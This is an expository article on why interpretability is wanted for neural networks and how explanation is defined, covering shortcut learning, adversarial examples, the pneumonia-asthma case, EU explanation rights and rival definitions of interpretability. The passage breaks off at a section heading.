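# Interpretability for Robust and Trustworthy Neural Networks: Why It Is Wanted and How Explanation Is Defined

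## What robustness, trust and explanation mean

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how or why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Researchers have competing definitions of the word, but most of them are thinking of neural networks, the programs behind present-day image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network gives good answers, rather than writing its decision rules themselves. The resulting network can be accurate without anyone knowing why it answers as it does. Many researchers think people should not rely on such a network for a diagnosis or a loan decision until somebody can explain it, while others think explanation is the wrong thing to require.

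### Neural networks, and why their numbers do not explain them

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the outputs might be a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The network computes the outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, suppose a unit uses that function and has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give an activation of 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. If the first input drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −0.5 and the activation is 0. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer.

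A neural network does simple arithmetic, but a great deal of it. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million adjustable numbers (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, 2020), and large language models have billions.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The developer supplies examples with the right answers attached, and a formula turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into one number, the loss. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. The training program moves every weight a little in that direction (w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η a small step size) and repeats this many times. The developer never states what to look for in a picture. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work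 on the internals of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and compute every activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that this is a complete description but deny that it amounts to understanding. They argue that nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights. Understanding, in their view, depends on compressing the network into something a person can grasp. Three rules, ranked by importance, are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, and a person can remember them. For the board game Go, nobody knows a list short enough to be useful. Researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not interpret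 even the shrunken versions. Most of what such a network contains came from the world, which is full of particulars that no formula generates, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them.

Lillicrap and Kording present this as a conjecture and allow that somebody may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It says that a satisfying description may not exist, but that it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. Such a description could still be far too long for a person to follow.

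One obvious way to shorten the description is to label each unit with whatever it responds to. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave an early reason for caution. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated a single unit shared a visible trait, such as a rounded lower stroke. But the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units shared traits that were just as clear, so the result gave no reason to label single units rather than mixtures. Later researchers, as Barez and colleagues recount, found that one unit often responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated.

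### Accuracy and spurious features

Developers can test a network even if they cannot understand how it works internally. They randomly set aside some labelled examples before training, then measure the share the trained network gets right, called its test accuracy. This guards against a network that has merely memorised its training data, but it can miss other problems, as a hypothetical case shows.

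Suppose a developer wants a network that sorts photographs of wild mushrooms into edible and poisonous. She has 1,000 photographs, half of each kind, from a photographer who shot the edible mushrooms on a wooden kitchen board and the poisonous ones on the moss where they grew. She trains the network on 800 photographs and tests it on the other 200, and it classifies all 200 correctly. But the network has learned to classify mushrooms by their background, labeling them edible if they are on wood and poisonous if they are on moss. A family then picks 50 mushrooms, 20 of them poisonous, and photographs them on a wooden table at home. The network classifies all 50 as edible. Its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 60%, and each of the 20 errors could kill someone.

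The wood is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions of use. A rule that depends on such a feature is a shortcut. The test could not have exposed this shortcut, because the 200 test photographs came from the same photographer, and on every one of them a rule about wood gives the same answer as a rule about caps and gills.

Real networks also learn unintended rules that fit their training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least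 three rules fitted the training data (shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended one. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, could not have used location this way.

In a larger case, *GridVQA-X* (2026) deliberately trained a model to use a shortcut when answering questions about the spatial relations between objects in an image. The model scored 100% on data like its training data and 49% on data that broke the shortcut. It stayed at 100% on questions that asked only about an object's attributes, so the fault was confined to spatial relations. The result shows how completely a perfect score can hide a shortcut, but not how common shortcuts are, because the researchers planted this one.

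*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision by the US standards agency NIST, calls for more than a random split: test sets should represent the conditions of expected use. Such a test set would have revealed the problem with the mushroom developer's model, but only if she had thought to include kitchen tables among those conditions.

### Distribution shift, adversarial examples and robustness

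The problem at the kitchen table was a distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differed systematically from the training data. Such a shift can happen without anyone intending it. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, because most cows in the training pictures stood on grass.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term, took an image x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that made f(x + r) = l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet classified all the altered versions as ostriches, although the typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1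 scale, which is hard for a person to see.

Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none. Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks trained separately on different examples, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one set of weights.

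Attempts to remove neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence got past seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and then all thirteen in a later batch. It concludes that no existing defence is at once scalable, provable and strong in practice.

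Robustness means keeping correct behaviour when inputs are altered, unusual or chosen by an adversary. It includes at least two requirements. Robustness to distribution shift concerns average performance, meaning how often f(x) is right when x comes from the new conditions. Robustness to adversarial examples concerns the worst case, and requires f(x + r) to stay right for every change r up to size ε. A network can meet one requirement and fail the other, so calling it robust means little without saying what it is robust to. NIST separates the two, defining robustness as steady performance across circumstances and listing adversarial examples under security.

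### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people have, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever they trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes this distinction, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on it. The family with the basket of mushrooms trusted a network that was not trustworthy, and a warier family might have distrusted one that was. Making people trust a system more is therefore an achievement only if the system is trustworthy.

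Both words also make sense only relative to a task. People trust someone to do something in particular, and a network that deserves trust with mushrooms on moss may not deserve it with mushrooms on wood.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most take trust to be reliance plus some further ingredient. Annette Baier held that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, as it may be when a friend lets you down. An alarm clock that breaks only disappoints you. By that standard, people merely rely on neural networks. Researchers can mostly debate interpretability without settling this, because they can use "trustworthy" in a weaker sense, to mean that a system does what those relying on it need it to do.

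A more damaging ambiguity is between trust and trustworthiness. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025) finds that researchers in human–computer interaction tend to study trust as a user's perception, while writers on deep learning and AI governance study trustworthiness as a set of system properties such as robustness, fairness and security. It also finds that papers on software engineering rarely separate the two. Some official definitions of trustworthiness include explanation. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, privacy and others, so a network that nobody can explain lacks one of these characteristics however well it performs. Whether explanation makes networks more trustworthy is an open question only under a narrower definition that leaves explanation out.

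### What people call an explanation

Suppose the family asks why the network classified a death cap as edible. Researchers could offer any of the following as an explanation.

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output, for instance a map that highlights the pixels of the table.
- A similar example is a training photograph that resembles the new one, here perhaps an edible mushroom on a wooden board.
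- A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the same mushroom on moss.
- A rule is an if-then statement that reproduces the network's decisions: if the background is wood, then edible.
- A concept found inside the network is a recognisable piece of information, such as "wood grain", that researchers have located in its activations.
- A circuit is a set of components inside the network, with the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour.
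- A language model's written reasoning is text that the model generates along with its answer and that reads like the steps leading to it.

These forms of explanation differ in how much they leave the reader to interpret. Zhang and colleagues rank rules as the most explicit and examples as the least, with attributions near the bottom because a person shown a highlighted patch of table must still infer that the table determined the output. Less explicit forms may be easier to use, however. *Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that rules and attribution charts suit engineers, and that lay people find examples simpler.

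*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a counterfactual as the minimal change to an input that flips the prediction. Szegedy and colleagues searched for very nearly the same thing when they made adversarial examples. A person can learn something from "On moss it would have been poisonous", but not from an invisible change to thousands of pixels, even though both changes flip the output.

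Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it can be fluent without being based on any evidence. Asadi (2026) reports in *Mirage* that leading models readily produced detailed descriptions and elaborate reasoning, including medical findings, about images they had not been given.

Researchers disagree about which of these explanations, if any, people should demand before they rely on a network. Some would leave the trained network as it is and explain it from outside, by relating its outputs to its inputs. Others would use only models whose decision rule people can follow directly, so no separate explanation is needed. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want an account of the network's internal mechanism. Another group starts with the user, arguing that a patient and an engineer need different things from an explanation. Others would rely on tests instead of explanations,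 provided the tests are much harder than checking the network on 200 photographs from the same photographer.

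## Why test accuracy is thought insufficient

The mushroom network is invented, but in the mid-1990s a group of medical researchers had to make a similar decision about whether to try out a neural network on pneumonia patients. They chose a less accurate model that they could read, and people who argue for interpretability still cite the case.

### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of past patients and compared them by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

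Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. On a second set, the neural networks were ahead by only about 0.02.

Another method learned if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

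The models had learned how likely patients were to die given the care they received, but the hospitals needed to know how likely patients were to die without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatic patients die if they go to intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home. The records contain only the first number. A model that predicts 5% matches the records, so it will do well on any test set drawn from them. But if a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because of that prediction, five times as many of them will die.

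This problem is harder to fix than the mushroom problem, where the developer could have tested her network on photographs of kitchen tables. The medical researchers could not have collected the missing outcomes without withholding intensive care from people who needed it. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern, since a simpler method had found it in the data, but nobody looked inside the networks to check. The researchers could have dealt with asthma by removing it from the inputs, retraining without asthmatic patients, or marking every asthmatic patient in the training data as having died. They rejected the networks because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia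 might also get especially aggressive treatment, and a network might then associate pregnancy with low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the second set of records, which covered 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they say someone would need to investigate before removing the patterns.

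The case is good evidence that a model with a high test score can still have learned a dangerous rule. It is weaker evidence that explaining a neural network would have helped, because nobody explained one. People found the problem by reading a more readable model of the same data, and they recognized it only because they knew that asthma is dangerous. Logistic regression, which was chosen over the neural network, was also less accurate. On the first set of records, it ranked the wrong patient as riskier in 23% of pairs, compared with 14% for the network. Nobody ran a trial to test whether the hidden patterns in the network would have done more harm than those extra errors.

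### The argument in four steps

The general argument for interpretability goes as follows.

1. A test score measures how often a model's outputs match the recorded answers in a particular set of data.
2. People often need something from a model that this score does not measure.
3. An account of how the model reaches its outputs would let people check for what the score leaves out.
4. So people should have such an account before they rely on the model for important decisions.

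The first step is true by definition, and the pneumonia case clearly illustrates the second. The third is less secure because it requires that the account be accurate and that its reader can recognise a mistake. The conclusion also requires an assumption that authors often leave unstated, which is that no other check would work as well with less effort.

### When the score and the real aim differ

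In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for interpretations because they want something the usual measures of a model miss. Those measures only compare the model's predictions with the right answers. Lipton concludes that the demand for interpretability arises from a mismatch between what training and testing measure and what matters when the model is used. For example, an employer may want a hiring model to choose productive workers and to be ethical and legal, but can train it directly only on some measure of productivity.

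He finds five aims in the literature:

- **Trust.** Many papers say that people must understand a model before they can trust it.
- **Causality.** Researchers hope that a model will point to causes, as a simple statistical model might link smoking to lung cancer. A model learns only associations, which may be due to some third factor, but an interpretation can suggest hypotheses for experiments.
- **Transferability.** People want a model to keep working when conditions change, including when its own use changes them. Lipton puts the pneumonia case here. He also gives the example of credit scores, which people can raise by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, although this makes them no better able to repay a debt.
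- **Informativeness.** A person who makes the final decision may need more than the model's answer. A student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper learns little from the name of one conference.
- **Fair and ethical decisions.** Some courts use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. An accuracy figure gives little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race.

Lipton is sceptical about the first of these aims. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, he says, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. He also considers other meanings of trust. It might be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, whether or not that understanding is useful. It might be confidence that the model will meet the real aims rather than the ones used in training. Or it might be a willingness to hand over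 control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If the model errs only where people also err, handing over control makes the results no worse.

His objection is right for any system tested under the conditions in which it will be used. The test score then measures how often the system will be right, and an explanation cannot improve on that measurement. The objection does not apply to the pneumonia networks, because they were accurate for patients who had received the usual care, and the hospitals wanted to change that care.

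Lipton shows that people want things that a test score leaves out, but for some of those things a different measurement would be enough, without an explanation. Anyone who wants to know whether a model errs where doctors err can give both the same cases and compare the answers. A lender can count the good borrowers its model rejects from each group to see whether it rejects more from one than from another.

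### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue more generally that the need for interpretability comes from an incomplete formulation of the problem. Some part of what people want is missing from the objective, the data or the tests, so they can neither train the model to achieve it nor score the model on it.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty in that it leads to a bias nobody has quantified. Engineers can put a number on the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, and statisticians can calculate the likely size of the errors that a small data set produces. In the pneumonia case, with records of ten times as many patients, the researchers could have estimated more precisely how often asthmatic patients died after intensive care, but they still could not have estimated how often such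 patients die at home.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which they consider test accuracy insufficient. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can completely specify, so researchers ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. In safety, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system such as a self-driving car might fail. In ethics, an idea of fairness may be too abstract to program, or there may be a bias nobody anticipated. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a medical system is designed to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will follow the treatment. Finally, two goals such as privacy and accuracy may conflict in ways people do not fully understand, even if each is well defined.

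The argument is strongest for safety and ethics, where the worry is a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Someone reading an explanation might notice such a fault, as the medical researchers did with asthma. The argument is weaker for conflicting goals. An explanation may show how much worse a model's predictions would be without some personal data, but people must still decide how much privacy to give up for better predictions.

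Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs no explanation if either unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system enough in real use, to trust its decisions even if it is imperfect. Their examples of such systems include advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

Mistakes in the aircraft example can kill hundreds of people. If the example is fair, high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation, and the conclusion of the four-step argument is too broad. It should apply only to important decisions for which people lack a long record of validated use. That still includes decisions made by new systems, which have no such record, and by systems whose conditions keep changing, since their record may no longer apply. The hospitals could have built up a record for their neural network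 only by letting it decide which patients to send home.

### Three claims about robustness

Zhang and colleagues sort the reasons for wanting interpretability into three groups. The first is reliability, for systems whose errors could kill people or lose a great deal of money. The second is ethics and law, including discrimination that a network learns from its training data. The third is science. They argue that when a network outperforms older models in a field such as genomics or astronomy, it must have found some unknown knowledge, which interpretability can help reveal. This argument is too strong as they state it. The mushroom network would have outperformed many classifiers that relied on the mushrooms themselves on its own test set, although it had learned only one photographer's habits.

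On reliability they are more careful. They say outright that interpretability does not make a model more reliable or improve its performance. It makes failures easier to detect, and it can help engineers find the cause and fix it. Surveys often move between several different claims here, and it helps to keep three of them apart:

- Explanation **causes** robustness: a network that people can explain is more robust for that reason.
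- Explanation **reveals** a lack of robustness: people who have an explanation find faults that they would otherwise miss.
- Explanation **justifies belief** in robustness: people who have an explanation and find no fault in it have good reason to think that the network is robust.

Suppose the mushroom developer gets a map that highlights the kitchen board in every photograph. The map reveals the fault but doesn't fix it, and the network will keep calling death caps edible until she collects better photographs and retrains it. An explanation could make the network robust directly only if requiring that people be able to follow the network changed what it learns. That is possible, but it is a separate claim, and only an experiment that compares networks trained with and without the requirement could establish it.

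Users and regulators most need the claim about justified belief, which also requires the most evidence. For example, an explanation method might be applied to 100 networks, 20 of which have a serious hidden fault. If it exposes the fault in half of the faulty networks and never raises a false alarm, it passes 90 networks, 10 of which are faulty. A network that passes therefore still has an 11% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% before the check. If the method exposed 19 of the 20 faults, that chance would be only about 1.2%. Explanations from the two methods could look equally reassuring to a reader. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often each method misses a fault, which they can measure only on networks whose faults they already know.

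A few striking successes therefore show that explanations can reveal faults, but not that a network is sound when its explanation reveals none. In the pneumonia case, the rule-learning method exposed the asthma pattern, and the researchers could read every rule it had learned. But according to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the method produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers did not realise in the 1990s that the patterns involving those conditions were also a problem.

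Doshi-Velez and Kim conflate two of these claims. They write that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can verify whether the reasoning is sound, which is a claim about justified belief. But their example, in which an explanation fails to match the causes at work and so exposes a possible problem, illustrates only how an explanation can reveal a fault.

### The legal right to an explanation

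The legal argument for explanation is independent of these claims. A person refused a loan may be entitled to reasons even if the lender's model is accurate and robust, because she needs them to dispute the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or wrong decisions if they do not know why an algorithm decided against them.

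In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with its own safeguards. Under the contract and consent exemptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

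Article 22 does not mention explanation. Zhang and colleagues infer the need for one, arguing that nobody can guarantee these rights without knowing how the network makes its decisions. The word does appear in recital 71, but recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves. Article 15(1)(h) comes closer, since it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but it does not specify how much information.

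The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency cited trade secrets and told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

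The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result in their own case. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

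The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that sounds reasonable but describes some other process, as the one the customer received seems to have done. They still seem to allow neural networks that nobody understands. The Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can work that out by changing the inputs and running the model again, without knowing what the weights do.

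The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two provisions. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment.

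Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also applies when a human makes the final decision, but it requires less detail about the system. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the text does not mention the system's internal logic. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

The two provisions apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

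Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally exempt systems already on the market unless their developers significantly change the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until these rules take effect, a person in the EU who wants to know why an algorithm turned her down will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

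## How explanation is defined and classified

The Court of Justice held that a company cannot explain a credit decision by handing over a complex formula. Some researchers would say the formula does explain the decision, although the customer cannot understand it, while others would not call it an explanation. Because definitions differ this much, a claim like "nobody can explain this network" has no fixed meaning unless its author defines "explain".

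### The main definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim call something interpretable if it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) quotes this definition, and Zhang and colleagues build their own on it. The original definition is broad enough to cover a rule, a picture or a paragraph, but it does not specify which human, how much effort the person should need, or whether the account has to be true. A false account of why the mushroom network classified a death cap as edible could also be in understandable terms.

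Zhang and colleagues object that the definition leaves the word "explanation" unclear, and they add two conditions. An explanation should ideally consist of if-then rules, or at least contain elements that a reader could turn into rules. Its terms should also come from knowledge of the task, such as patches or concepts like colours and materials for images, rather than single pixels, and motifs (short recurring patterns) for genetic sequences.

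Length does not matter under this definition. Zhang and colleagues consider the source code of the Linux operating system interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer. They say the same of a deep decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the input that ends in an answer.

For Lipton, length can matter a great deal. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws further information from a model after training without necessarily showing how it works. He then finds three notions of transparency in the literature:

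- A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one question in a tree asks whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, will arrive at a single solution. They have no such guarantee for deep networks.

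Lipton therefore denies that trees, rule lists and linear models are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep tree. He also distinguishes simulating one prediction from understanding the whole model. For example, a tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can have 2²⁰ endpoints, just over a million. A person could follow one case through it in a few minutes but could not hold the whole tree in mind.

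Decomposability can also give false reassurance. Lipton says that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe a similar dispute in a lawsuit over admissions to Harvard University. Harvard's research office had fitted a model in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a statistically significant weight of −0.418. An expert report on Harvard's side accounted for certain other variables and found no significant effect. Being able to read the weights in both models did not settle whether Harvard had discriminated.

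People have none of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. They can give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. Lipton cites reports that admissions officers have often used terms like "leadership" and "originality" to disguise racial or gender discrimination, and he warns that post-hoc explanations of models could mislead in the same way.

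Gilpin and colleagues try to exclude misleading explanations by requiring them to be both interpretable and complete. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for its user and uses words the user understands. It is complete if it describes the system accurately, and more complete if it lets people predict the system's behaviour in more situations. A list of every parameter and operation is perfectly complete, but for ResNet, a popular image classifier, it would contain about 50 million parameters and the roughly 10 billion operations needed to process a single picture.

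The descriptions that people find easiest to understand often predict little. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge an explanation method at several levels of detail, from the simplest description to the most complete. They consider it unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limitations those users cannot understand.

Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, so the aim is to learn about what the data describes, such as mushrooms or patients, rather than about the network. Errors can enter through both the model and its interpretation. Predictive accuracy measures how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy measures how well the interpretation captures what the model learned. The result must also be relevant, meaning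 that it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

A map that highlights the kitchen board has high descriptive accuracy, because the mushroom network relied on the board. The map is worthless as a source of knowledge about mushrooms, but it would still be valuable to an auditor. Murdoch and colleagues accept that descriptive accuracy may matter more than predictive accuracy when people use an interpretation to check a model.

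Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use four established accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to argue that neural networks are already explainable. On the deductive-nomological account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The particular facts are the numbers that make up the image. The weights, together with the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, serve as laws. The grade follows from these by arithmetic. More layers make the deduction longer, but it remains a deduction. They make similar arguments for the other three accounts, which are based on statistical laws, causes and mechanisms.

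They argue that complexity threatens understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. Interpretation is the process of turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. For positive inputs alone, the explanation simplifies to "the output equals the input".

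Some philosophers object that an explanation is only good if it suits its audience. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people can explain things they do not understand, and often do so while learning. The dispute is partly about words, since Lillicrap and Kording also accept that the weights describe a network completely and deny only that this amounts to understanding. But the choice of words can have consequences. On the view of Erasmus and colleagues, a lender that printed out its model's weights would have explained its decision, but the Court has ruled that this is not enough.

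Whether an account counts as an explanation depends on the definition used. Suppose someone offers three accounts of how a mushroom classifier works. The first lists all the network's weights. The second is a decision tree with a million endpoints that tests features of the gills and caps and matches the classifier's decisions exactly. The third is a readable but false sentence that attributes the decision to the pale cap when the network actually used the wooden board.

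| Definition | All the weights | Exact tree with a million endpoints | Readable but false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Excluded | Unclear, since a person can understand each question but not the whole | Not clearly excluded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Excluded, since weights are not terms from the task | Included | Not clearly excluded |
| Lipton | Neither simulatable nor decomposable | Decomposable, but not simulatable as a whole | A misleading post-hoc explanation |
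| Gilpin and colleagues | Complete but not interpretable | Complete but too long to be interpretable | Interpretable but not complete |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Descriptively accurate but not relevant | Descriptively accurate, and relevant if the audience can use it | Descriptively inaccurate |
| Erasmus and colleagues | An explanation | An explanation that may need interpreting | Not an explanation |

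Someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom should care most about the last column. A definition that mentions only understanding needs a separate requirement that the explanation be correct.

### Interpretability and explainability

Zhang and colleagues use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Authors who distinguish them do so in incompatible ways. Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that an interpretable model is not always explainable because an explainable model must also be complete. Erasmus and colleagues hold that every network is explainable, however hard it is to understand.

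Researchers were still proposing new distinctions in 2026. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand, at least approximately, how a model arrives at its output, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing scientific knowledge. Newton's theory of gravity is both interpretable and explainable. A network layer is interpretable but not explainable if a physicist can see which visual patterns it responds to but cannot match them to anything in physics.

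Gambhir and colleagues say that models with the opposite combination generally do not exist, because a scientist has to identify some part or behaviour of a model before relating it to theory. Their examples suggest that both properties are matters of degree. They list AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable, but add that biologists can partly explain its predictions because its design uses the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have linked histories of mutation.

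Gambhir and colleagues agree with Gilpin and colleagues that explainability requires interpretability, but they define interpretability differently. Suppose a lender has a short list of rules about anonymous data, such as "if column 17 is above 3, refuse the loan". Gambhir and colleagues would call the list interpretable because anyone can follow it, but not explainable until someone finds out what column 17 measures. Gilpin and colleagues would call it complete but not interpretable, because the customer does not know what its terms mean. Zhang and colleagues would also deny that it is interpretable.

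Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" to describe what people do rather than to sort models into kinds. The General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) is for recording how an explanation method gets from evidence to an account that someone reads. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an explanation. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event understandable. For example, a bank analyst interprets a model and writes an explanatory letter to a customer, who must then interpret the letter. Separating interpretation from explanation helps locate failures, since the analyst may understand the model perfectly and still write a letter that the customer misreads. The distinction does not establish that the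 letter is correct, which Zhong leaves to separate tests.

Each of these usages is internally consistent, and no experiment could show that one is right. But because they differ, it is risky to combine claims from different papers. A network that is explainable but not interpretable is the normal case for Erasmus and colleagues, if "not interpretable" means that people cannot understand it as it stands, but a contradiction for Gilpin and colleagues. Lipton recommends that anyone who claims a model is interpretable first define the term and then show that the model meets the definition.

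### Three ways to classify explanations

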